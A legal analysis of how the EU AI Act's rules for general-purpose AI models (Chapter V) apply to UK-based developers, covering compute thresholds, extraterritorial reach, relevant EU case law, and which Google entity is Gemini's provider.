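# UK Frontier AI Developers and the EU AI Act

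## What the EU AI Act asks of model developers, and who the UK developers are

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns products that use AI, such as software for screening job applicants, but Chapter V puts duties on the companies that make the large models those products are built on. A UK developer comes under Chapter V when it places such a model on the EU market. Being based in the UK makes no difference, because Article 2(1)(a) covers providers both in the Union and in a "third country", which the UK has been since Brexit. The article's current text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole Act.

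Article 3(3) defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay for it. A London company that offers its model to customers in Dublin or Berlin therefore has the same duties as a company in Paris, and usually must also appoint a representative in the EU.

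### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. Article 3 does not define "AI model" on its own, but Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, describes a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, the Gemini chatbot app is a system built on Google's Gemini models. A company that builds a system on a model is a "downstream provider", even if it made the model itself.

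The Act's "high-risk" rules apply to AI systems based on their purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams. Chapter V applies to models, however people later use them. A British firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model therefore needs to consider the high-risk rules, but usually not Chapter V.

Chapter V covers only general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(63) defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

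### What 10^23 and 10^25 do

Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text.

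The figure corresponds roughly to a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, trained on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. One billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^23 FLOP. A model with a hundred times as many parameters, trained on the same data, would take just over 10^25 FLOP, the Act's other threshold.

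Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft set the threshold at 10^22. Raising it to 10^23 excludes some small models. The Commission explained that the reference models below 10^23 in its draft came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act is meant to cover.

The 10^23 FLOP criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is out of scope because it does one narrow job, as are models that only upscale images, generate music or play chess. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be in scope if, exceptionally, it is general. The threshold is a rule of thumb in a non-binding document, so a developer near it has to look at what its model can do.

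Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities is classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its provider has additional duties. Systemic risks are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

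A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties apply until the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

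Compute is a crude measure, and Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by a London law firm, argues that a compute threshold is both too broad and too narrow. As models grow, more of them will cross 10^25, although the rules were meant for the few most powerful. A "student" model can also gain much of a stronger "teacher" model's ability by training on its outputs, which is called distillation, but the Commission's guidelines don't count the teacher's compute towards the student's total. The Commission can partly address this by using its power to designate models, at least if it acts quickly. That power doesn't cover the firm's other example, a specialised model for finding software vulnerabilities or for biological research. Only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk, so a specialised model is exempt from these duties however dangerous it is.

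### The duties

Chapter V has a basic tier for every provider of a general-purpose model and a second tier for models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Article | Who has it | Exemption for open-source models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | 53(1)(a) | All providers | Yes, unless systemic risk |
| Information for downstream providers | 53(1)(b) | All providers | Yes, unless systemic risk |
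| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | All providers | No |
| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | All providers | No |
| Authorised representative in the EU | 54 | Providers outside the EU | Yes, unless systemic risk |
| Notification to the Commission | 52(1) | Systemic risk only | No |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | 55(1)(a) | Systemic risk only | No |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | 55(1)(b) | Systemic risk only | No |
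| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | Systemic risk only | No |
| Cybersecurity | 55(1)(d) | Systemic risk only | No |

The Act requires developers to prepare two sets of documents. The first is a technical file that describes how the developer trained and tested the model and gives the evaluation results. The European Commission lists architecture, computing resources and energy consumption among the file's contents. The developer must provide the file to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, on request. The second set is for downstream providers, the companies that build on the model, and the developer must offer it without waiting for a request. It must be good enough for them to understand the model's limits and meet their own obligations under the Act.

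EU copyright law lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining. Article 53(1)(c) requires model providers to have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. The training summary follows an official template and is public.

Appointing a representative is the only duty in the basic tier that applies to a British company but not to an EU competitor. The provider must do this by written mandate before placing the model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and answers to the AI Office alongside the provider or in its place. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI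 Office why.

A provider in the second tier must first give notification, within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities or of it becoming known that the model will. Freshfields points out that the two weeks can start before training ends, because a laboratory usually plans its compute budget in advance.

The evaluations must follow standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The cybersecurity duty covers the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Articles 53 to 55 do not require official approval before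 a model is released. The provider tests and documents the model, and the Commission may examine the tests and documents afterwards.

### The timetable, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers that have placed a new model on the EU market since then have had to comply immediately. For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026.

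Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Freshfields' account of the guidelines, they do not have to retrain these models if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, or if information about the training data no longer exists, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act, but not the rules for models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It moved the main rules for high-risk systems, most of them due on 2 August 2026, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The EU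 delayed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready (recital 40).

The Omnibus did not change the duties on model developers. The European Parliament and Council amended only one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6), which covers how the Commission assesses codes of practice. They kept the chapter's start date of 2 August 2025, set in Article 113, and the August 2027 deadline for older models, set in Article 111. The European Commission's official web page *Article 53* labels every passage the Omnibus changed, and it has no such label on that article. The delay to the AI Act applies to other parts of the law, so it gives British developers no extra time to meet these duties.

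### The legal weight of the guidelines and the Code

Two non-binding documents from July 2025 give compliance teams the detail they need to apply these fairly short articles. The guidelines set out how the European Commission interprets the Act, including what counts as a general-purpose model, who the provider is, what placing on the market means, and when the open-source exemptions apply. The Commission says that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a developer that disagrees with the guidelines can argue its case there. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V and has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so ignoring them is riskier than their non-binding status suggests.

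The Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with the Act. Independent experts delivered it on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters match the duties in Article 53. Its safety and security chapter matches Article 55, so only developers of models with systemic risk need it. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard with official status in EU law) replaces it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

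How much protection a signature buys is uncertain. Compliance with a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities start from the assumption that the company has met the duties the standard covers. The Code brings no such presumption. The European Parliament and Council made this explicit in recital 41 of the Omnibus, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally, although Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code. The recital makes the intention clear enough: a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate will do. (It cites Article 54(2) for the point, apparently a slip for 55(2).)

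Slaughter and May is lukewarm about signing the Code. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the firm thinks its commitments go further than the Act in many areas. The firm expects signatories to gain some goodwill and some ready-made defences. In its view, a non-signatory with a well-documented alternative may be just as compliant, while one without an alternative is the most exposed. That seems right, and it applies equally to British and French companies.

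### Who could count as a UK developer

EU law has no category of "UK developer". Chapter V applies to companies that provide general-purpose models on the EU market, and their location affects only whether they need a representative. Any list of British developers therefore depends on how its compiler defines "British".

Google DeepMind is the obvious candidate by capability. It is headquartered in London and develops the Gemini models, which are general-purpose and among the strongest in the world. But it belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company, and the models reach customers under Google's name, so it is unclear which company in the group is the provider under the Act.

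Stability AI, also in London, is known for Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate images from text and whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. The Commission considers that image generators can be general-purpose models, although it accepts that they usually have a narrower range of uses than language models. A particular Stability model therefore passes the indicative test only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Calling the company a "frontier" developer is harder to justify if the word refers to models near the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

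Beyond these two, the list becomes speculative. London has other prominent AI companies, including Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, and Isomorphic Labs, which works on drug discovery. The Commission's examples suggest that models like theirs are out of scope. A system trained only to model the weather is out of scope at 10^24 FLOP, and one trained only to drive or to predict molecular structures presumably is too. It is harder to establish whether any of the newer London laboratories has released a general-purpose model of its own. A laboratory's research models fall outside the definition until it places them on the EU market, regardless of its funding or founders.

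Many more British companies adapt other companies' models, and few of them will become providers by doing so. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33 times the amount that suggests a model is general-purpose. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A company that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

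Whether Google DeepMind and Stability AI count as UK developers depends on the definition. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an UnHerd comment piece about a British bill, wrote that the UK has no developer of its own that makes models for a wide range of tasks, and that it depends on American and Chinese ones. Smith did not say what makes a developer Britain's own. The claim holds if "its own" refers to ownership, which rules out Google DeepMind, and if "a wide range of tasks" excludes image generators, which would rule out Stability AI. If location is the test, the claim is wrong, because Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, has its headquarters in London.

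It is reasonable to consider ownership for Smith's purpose, since a foreign parent company can decide whether Britain gets a model at all. But ownership doesn't change how Chapter V applies, because the definition of a provider doesn't mention shareholders' nationality. A model from a wholly British-owned company and a model from an American subsidiary in London come under the same articles once they are on the EU market.

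## How the Act reaches companies outside the EU

A British developer comes under Chapter V when it releases a model in the EU, and the legal argument is about how much that release can justify. The EU passed the Act under its power to regulate its own market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus that amended the Act in July 2026, cites in its preamble Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make its internal market work. The original Act rests on the same article and on another about personal data. Neither article gives the EU a general power over AI research in other countries, so its claim over a London laboratory depends on the laboratory's link to the EU market.

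### Two ways into the Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act lists the people and companies the law covers. Article 2(1)(a) brings in British developers because it covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The location of a company's engineers and servers makes no difference.

Point (c) covers providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) in third countries when someone uses the system's output in the EU, even if nobody offers the system itself there. *Recital 22* explains the purpose with the example of an EU company that hires a contractor abroad to run a high-risk system on data from the EU and send back only the results. Without point (c), a bank in Paris could send its loan applications to Manchester for scoring and avoid the rules that would apply if it ran the same software itself.

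The wording covers much more than outsourcing. Slaughter and May give the example that a single piece of AI-generated content made in India or the United States could bring the system's provider into scope if it is shared on social media in the EU. The Commission has tried to narrow this in its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, writing that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use further down the chain should not trigger the obligations on its own. But the firm notes that it is unclear how a provider would prove that a use was unauthorised, because other Commission guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough. Recital 22 gives some support to a narrower reading, since it refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article requires only that the output "is used" there. A court can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to override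 it.

*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), an article in the journal Data Protection Ireland, contrasts this breadth with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR applies to companies with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to individuals in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Those tests depend on what the company itself does towards people in the EU, whereas the AI Act's output rule can bring a company into scope because of what somebody else does with a document.

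Point (c), however, refers only to systems, as does Recital 22. Point (a) names both systems and models, so the omission of models from point (c) looks deliberate. The use of a model's output in the EU therefore does not by itself bring the model's developer under Chapter V.

Suppose a London company offers a language model only to UK customers, and a consultancy in Leeds uses it to write a market report for a client in Lyon. If the consultancy uses the London company's chatbot, which is an AI system, point (c) may bring both companies under the rules for systems, such as the transparency duties that took effect in August 2026. But the London company doesn't have to give the AI Office a technical file or a risk assessment for the underlying model, because nobody has placed the model on the EU market.

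A London company may supply a model only in the UK to a consultancy that builds it into an app and sells the app in Lyon. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model is placed on the EU market as soon as the app is, and the London company is its provider unless it had clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU. The Commission says it wants all general-purpose models used in the Union to comply with the Act.

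This is probably the Commission's most contestable reading of the Act's scope. Placing a model on the market requires a commercial supply in the EU, and in the example only the consultancy supplies anything there. Under Recital 97, the rules for models continue to apply when a model forms part of a system, but the recital's specific example is a provider that puts its own model into its own system. A court might accept the Commission's extension as a way to prevent evasion, or hold that it goes further than the text allows. The risk falls on British developers that license models to other British companies without considering where the resulting products go.

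Under the guidelines, some internal uses also count as placing a model on the market, such as when a company keeps a model in-house but depends on it to supply third parties with a product or service. The guidelines don't specify where those third parties must be. Read literally, this would cover a London laboratory that uses an unreleased model to run a service for British customers only. The European Commission has since published a narrower version on its AI Act help desk, which refers to third parties "on the Union market". But the help desk says that internal use counts "at least" in such cases, so the Commission could still apply the rule more broadly.

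### The Commission's position on where a model is made

The Commission considers it irrelevant where a model was developed once the model is available in the EU. In its guidelines, it bases this view on the reference to third countries in Article 2(1)(a), and its help desk describes the Act as regulating models on the Union market "including their development and use". The Commission also applies the duties only to the provider, so a British company can't pass them to its cloud host or to an EU customer.

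Other parts of the Act support this position. *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, notes that under Recital 106 providers should respect EU copyright law wherever they train their models, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under weaker rules. The firm adds that foreign providers need a representative so that the EU has someone within its jurisdiction to hold accountable.

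Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes "placing on the market" as attaching legal duties to whoever effectively controls the AI's introduction into the EU market. This fits the ordinary case, in which a laboratory decides to open its model to European customers, but it fits the Leeds example poorly, because there the consultancy makes that decision and the Commission would hold the laboratory responsible.

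All this is the Commission's interpretation, and only the Court of Justice can settle whether it is correct. A developer could bring the question to the Court of Justice by asking the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul a Commission decision and then appealing on points of law. A national court could also refer the question. Until the Court of Justice rules on Chapter V, the best guide is how the EU's courts have treated other laws that apply outside the EU.

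### Market entry as the trigger

In *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014), the legal scholar Joanne Scott distinguishes extraterritorial measures from "territorial extension". Scott calls a measure extraterritorial if it imposes obligations on people who have no relevant territorial connection with the regulator. A law that uses territorial extension applies because of something that happens inside the territory, such as a sale, but requires the regulator to look at conduct abroad to decide whether the company has complied. Scott found that the EU rarely passes laws that are extraterritorial in this sense and often uses territorial extension.

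EU product regulation often applies to companies outside the EU because they sell there. For example, a British factory that sells medicines in the EU has to follow EU manufacturing standards. This is not generally seen as the EU governing British factories, because the standards apply only as a condition of selling in the EU.

Under Chapter V, releasing a model in the EU triggers the duties, and the AI Office then looks at how the company trained, tested and secured the model, wherever it did so. The rule covering AI systems whose output is used in the EU is closer to true extraterritoriality, because the provider may have neither created nor wanted the connection to the EU.

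Under international law, a state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a sufficient connection to that conduct, but it may not send officials to enforce them in another country without that country's consent. The EU can therefore require a London laboratory to keep a technical file, but its officials may not enter the building to take the file without the UK's consent.

### What the EU's courts have accepted

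Most of the case law on how EU law reaches foreign companies comes from competition law. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers from outside the European Community challenged a Commission decision that they had coordinated prices for European customers. The Court of Justice held that jurisdiction depended on where the producers implemented the agreement, not where they made it, and that they had implemented it by selling in the Community, whether through local subsidiaries or directly from abroad. Similarly, a London company that serves customers in Berlin from British servers acts in the EU market even if it has no office there.

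*Gencor* (1999) concerned a merger of platinum businesses in South Africa. The court now called the General Court held that the EU could block the merger if an "immediate and substantial effect" in the Community was foreseeable. The South African authorities had not objected to the merger, but the court found no conflict with South African law, which allowed the merger but did not require it. By the same reasoning, a British developer seeking to escape an EU duty would need to show that British law requires what the EU forbids, not just that British law is more permissive.

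In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice confirmed that the effects test is an alternative to the implementation test. Intel argued that the EU had no jurisdiction over its agreements with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo about processors for delivery in China. The Court disagreed because the agreements were part of a wider strategy to keep laptops with a rival's chips off the market, including in Europe. Probable effects were enough to establish jurisdiction. A developer that routes its model through a non-EU intermediary therefore cannot count on the Court assessing that contract in isolation.

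The closest precedent is the aviation emissions case, C-366/10 (2011), because it concerned legislation that set conditions for access. The EU required airlines to surrender emissions allowances for flights to or from its airports, and it counted emissions from the whole flight, including the parts over the ocean and other countries. American airlines and their trade association brought the case in London against a British minister, when the UK was still a member state. The Court of Justice upheld the scheme. It reasoned that aircraft at EU airports are on EU territory, and that the EU may require operators to meet its criteria as a condition of commercial activity there, even if part of the pollution starts elsewhere.

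If the Court treats a model as it treated a flight, training it in London will not take it outside the Act. But the analogy is weaker for a model that a company serves from Britain, because an aircraft is physically in the EU when it lands, whereas only the model's answers cross the border. A developer in that position would find *Wood Pulp* harder to get around, because direct sales from abroad were enough for EU law to apply in that case.

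*Google v CNIL* (2019) shows a limit on the reach of EU law outside the EU. The French data protection authority wanted Google to remove certain search results from every version of its search engine. The Court held that EU law, as it stood, required Google to remove them only from the versions for the member states, and to take measures to prevent or seriously discourage users in the EU from finding the links through other versions. The Court considered that the EU legislature could have imposed a worldwide duty but had not shown that it chose to.

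Article 2(1)(a) explicitly covers providers in third countries, which supports the Commission's main claim. The legislature left models out of point (c), which weakens any attempt to apply the output rule to them. The effects test might allow the EU to legislate for a model that a company never releases in the EU but that causes serious harm there, for example because criminals use it for cyberattacks. Chapter V does not cover that case, because it applies only to models placed on the EU market.

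### The objection that Chapter V regulates work in London

A developer could accept all these cases and still object that Chapter V regulates too much of its development work. A London company might plan to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and release it across Europe nine months later. The Commission would expect the company to estimate the compute before the main training run and, because the estimate is above 10^25, to notify the Commission within two weeks. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model's life cycle begins when that run starts. The company would have to assess and mitigate risks throughout the life cycle, and its security duty would cover the hardware. It would therefore be adjusting its work in Britain to EU rules for most of a year before it had any European customers for the model.

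Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market, which appears to rule out duties during development. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, accepts this as the general rule but maintains that some duties explicitly or implicitly cover the development of models intended for the market. Its examples are notification, the documentation of training and testing, and the assessment of systemic risks. Article 55(1)(b) extends that assessment to risks that stem from a model's "development". The AI Office expects its discussions with providers of these models to start early in development.

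The Act's definitions make the Commission's position harder to defend. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. Read literally, these definitions mean that neither a provider nor a general-purpose model exists during training. The more defensible view is that the duties become enforceable when the company releases the model in the EU, and that the Commission may then examine what the company did beforehand. On this view, a company that never releases the model there would have broken no rule.

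That view works well for documentation and reasonably well for risk assessment, but badly for notification. The two-week notification period starts when the developer knows that its model will cross the threshold. A company that trained a model for British customers and decided six months later to offer it in France would have missed the deadline before it had any reason to notify. The sensible solution is to count from the decision to enter the EU market, but Article 52 has no such rule.

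The EU's answer to the wider objection is that nobody has to sell a model in the EU, and a company that does so accepts the conditions. The Court of Justice held essentially the same about the airlines. Article 55(1)(b) also limits the Act's reach, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", not every risk the model poses anywhere.

I find this convincing for most of Chapter V, though it weakens in two situations.

 

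The EU has no legal authority over the models that developers offer in the UK, but its rules may still shape them because a model is hard to divide by region. A developer trains a model once and serves the same weights to users in the UK and the EU, so a change made during training to satisfy the AI Office reaches both. Slaughter and May observe that running different versions of a model in different regions often takes a prohibitive amount of computation. They expect some providers to make changes worldwide instead, as Anthropic has already done in response to EU rules.

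Developers also do not always choose whether their models enter the EU. In the Leeds example, the consultancy takes the model into the EU, and the London company could only choose whether to forbid this in advance. Its silence was consent only if it knew that silence would count as agreement.

A more common complaint, that the EU market of about 450 million people is too large to refuse, fairly describes the commercial pressure but has little legal force. The Court did not consider whether American airlines could afford to stop flying to Europe.

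### American objections and British practice

The US government has objected most loudly to the EU's reach. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. In a White House memorandum later that month, the administration objected to foreign governments exerting "extraterritorial authority" over American companies and threatened tariffs and other responses. The memorandum mainly targeted digital taxes, fines and platform rules, not Chapter V, but the same objection would apply to any EU decision against an American model developer.

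This argument is legally awkward for the United States, whose own courts pioneered the effects test in a 1945 antitrust case about aluminium, but it may work politically. After the airlines lost in Luxembourg, Congress passed a law in 2012 that allowed the transport secretary to bar American carriers from taking part in the emissions scheme. China also opposed the scheme, and the EU responded to the diplomatic pressure by suspending it for flights between Europe and the rest of the world. A British developer with an American parent might benefit from similar pressure, while an independent one would have to rely on the British government.

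The British government would find it hard to object in principle to the Act's reach, because UK law has a similar reach. The UK GDPR kept the EU's tests after Brexit and applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour there. The British regulator has relied on it against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers foreign services that have a significant number of UK users or target the UK. It can also cover a service that people in the UK can use if there are reasonable grounds to think it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The British cyber bill that Smith wrote about would add powers over foreign AI firms.

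These laws do not prove that Chapter V is lawful, but they are some evidence that it is, since international law on jurisdiction develops largely from what states do and tolerate. A British critic could respond that the Online Safety Act's main duties extend only to a service's design, operation and use in the UK, or as it affects UK users. Chapter V has no equivalent limit on its documentation and security duties, which apply to the whole model.

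### Where the EU market ends

The "Union market" covers the EU's 27 member states. The European Economic Area (EEA) also includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are in the single market but not the EU. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and the Omnibus both carry the label "Text with EEA relevance", but the label does not extend the Act to those three countries. The Act applies there only once the EEA Joint Committee, in which they sit with the EU, adds it to the EEA Agreement and that decision takes effect.

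The Act extends to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein only when the EEA Joint Committee incorporates it into the EEA Agreement. The committee had not done this by mid-2025, when the Norwegian government consulted on a national law to apply the Act. A developer that plans a release in Norway but not in the EU should therefore check whether a committee decision is in force, and from what date. Once it is, references to the Union's territory generally include the three countries, and a first release in Oslo would count as placing a model on the market. Until then, a Norwegian developer is in the same position as a British one. This matters little to a company that releases its model across Europe, because sales in any member state already bring it under Chapter V.

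Under the Windsor Framework, the 2023 revision of Northern Ireland's post-Brexit terms, some EU laws, mostly on goods, still apply there so that products can cross the Irish border without checks. The list of these laws did not include the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The UK and the EU can add a new law of this kind only by agreement in their Joint Committee. Without such an agreement, Chapter V does not apply in Northern Ireland, and a release only to customers in Belfast is not a release on the EU market.

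A few AI provisions can still reach Northern Ireland through product law, because amendments to listed laws normally apply there automatically unless the UK blocks them through a procedure called the Stormont Brake. The AI Act amended the EU's approval rules for cars, motorcycles and tractors, which are on the list, to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components in those vehicles. The Omnibus amended the EU's machinery regulation, which replaces a directive on the list. These changes may affect Northern Irish manufacturers of AI-equipped machines, but they place no duties on developers of general-purpose models.

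A Belfast developer that sells its model to a customer in Dublin is a third-country provider, just as a London developer would be. Article 54 usually requires such a provider to appoint an authorised representative established in the Union, so a representative based in Belfast does not qualify.

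## Google DeepMind: a London laboratory inside an American company

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and develops the Gemini models, but Google names Google Ireland Limited, in Dublin, as their provider in the EU. If Google has identified the provider correctly, neither the London laboratory nor the American parent has any Chapter V duties of its own for Gemini.

Google names the provider in the training summary that Article 53(1)(d) requires. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, dated 2 July 2026, lists Google Ireland as provider and November 2025 as the month the family reached the EU market. The field for an authorised representative is blank. Google's summary for Gemma 4, a family of smaller models with downloadable weights, also lists Google Ireland as provider and leaves that field blank.

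The consumer terms support the same conclusion. Under Google's general terms of service, Google Ireland supplies the company's services in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) applies the same split to the Gemini app and lists Google LLC, the main American operating company, as the supplier everywhere else, including the UK.

These terms are only indirect evidence about the model, because the app is an AI system. *General-purpose AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, notes that a system and the model inside it may have different providers. Business customers may also contract with other companies in the group. Google Cloud's *Google Contracting Entity* lists Google Cloud EMEA Limited for most of Europe and separate companies for France, Italy and Poland. Only the first supply of a model in the EU counts as placing it on the market,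 so a Google company that later resells Gemini does not become its provider.

### Whether Google Ireland fits the definition

Google Ireland fairly easily meets the part of Article 3(3) about placing the model on the market under its own name or trademark. It supplies Gemini to European consumers and has "Google" in its name, although the trademark belongs to Google LLC.

It is harder to show that Google Ireland developed Gemini or had it developed. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research team based mainly in California. Dublin is better known as Google's European commercial base. Vanessa Hartley, who heads Google Ireland, is also vice president of large customer sales for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google Ireland's chief on deepfakes, ethics, and EU regulation*.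 If Google Ireland qualifies at all, it is probably as a company that has the model developed by others.

Under the Commission's guidelines, if one company has another develop a model for it and then releases the model, the company that releases it is the provider. The developer is a contractor and has no Chapter V duties for that model. In corporate groups, one subsidiary often pays another for research and receives rights to the results. DeepMind's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, has reported income in its accounts from research for other Alphabet companies.

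That fits the guidelines' example, but it does not show that Google Ireland was the customer. Google LLC may have commissioned the work and licensed the finished model to Dublin. Google Ireland would then look more like a distributor. Google LLC would have the better claim to be the provider, since it had the model developed and supplies it in Europe under its own trademark through a subsidiary. Which company is the provider depends on contracts within the group that outsiders can't see.

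Google's entry on the form does not bind the Commission, but the Commission has little reason to challenge it, because a provider in Dublin is within EU jurisdiction and has assets there. The Commission might look more closely if Google Ireland could not obtain documents or get a fault in the model corrected.

### Joint development and the corporate group

Gemini's developers work in several countries, so the guidelines' rule on joint development might also seem relevant. Freshfields report that when several organisations develop a model as a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself. Under that rule, Gemini's provider would probably be whichever company directs the programme, and that company is more likely to be in London or California than in Dublin.

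However, the analogy is weak. Members of a consortium are usually independent, and the rule helps choose between them when none has commissioned the model from the others. Companies in a group have a common parent, which can assign their roles by contract. The coordinator in the Commission's example also releases the model, whereas Google DeepMind develops Gemini for release as a Google product.

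Another possibility is to treat the whole Alphabet group as the provider. EU competition law often treats companies under common control as a single "undertaking" and can hold a parent liable for what its subsidiary did. The AI Act's definition of a provider instead refers to a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body, which suggests that the provider is a particular company rather than the group.

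The 2026 Omnibus supports that reading. As published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, it gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both, or when the two come from "providers forming part of the same undertaking". That phrase only makes sense if one undertaking can contain several providers. It also means that Google could not move the Gemini app to a national regulator by assigning the app and the model to different subsidiaries. (There are exceptions, including for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.)

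The size of a fine could also depend on which company is the provider. Article 101 caps fines on model providers at 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't specify whether that means the turnover of a subsidiary or of the whole group. The Commission would have an interest in arguing for the group's turnover, as in competition cases, but Google could dispute that based on the wording.

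### Whether an EU subsidiary replaces the representative

A provider established in the EU does not need an authorised representative, which would explain why that field is blank in the Gemini summary. Google does not release Gemini's weights, so it can't use the open-source exemption, and the blank makes sense only if the provider is an EU company. The blank in the Gemma summary is weaker evidence of an EU provider, because a provider of open models may be exempt wherever it is based.

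Owning a subsidiary in the EU does not by itself exempt a provider established elsewhere from appointing a representative. If Google LLC were the provider, it would need one because it is established in the United States, however many people the group employed in Dublin. Google Ireland could be the representative, but only under a written mandate.

Companies used to the GDPR may find this surprising. Under Recital 22 of the GDPR, a foreign company can have an establishment in the EU through a subsidiary, and a company with an establishment there may not need a GDPR representative. Chapter V of the AI Act has no similar provision. Article 54 depends on where the provider itself is established, and a subsidiary is a separate legal person.

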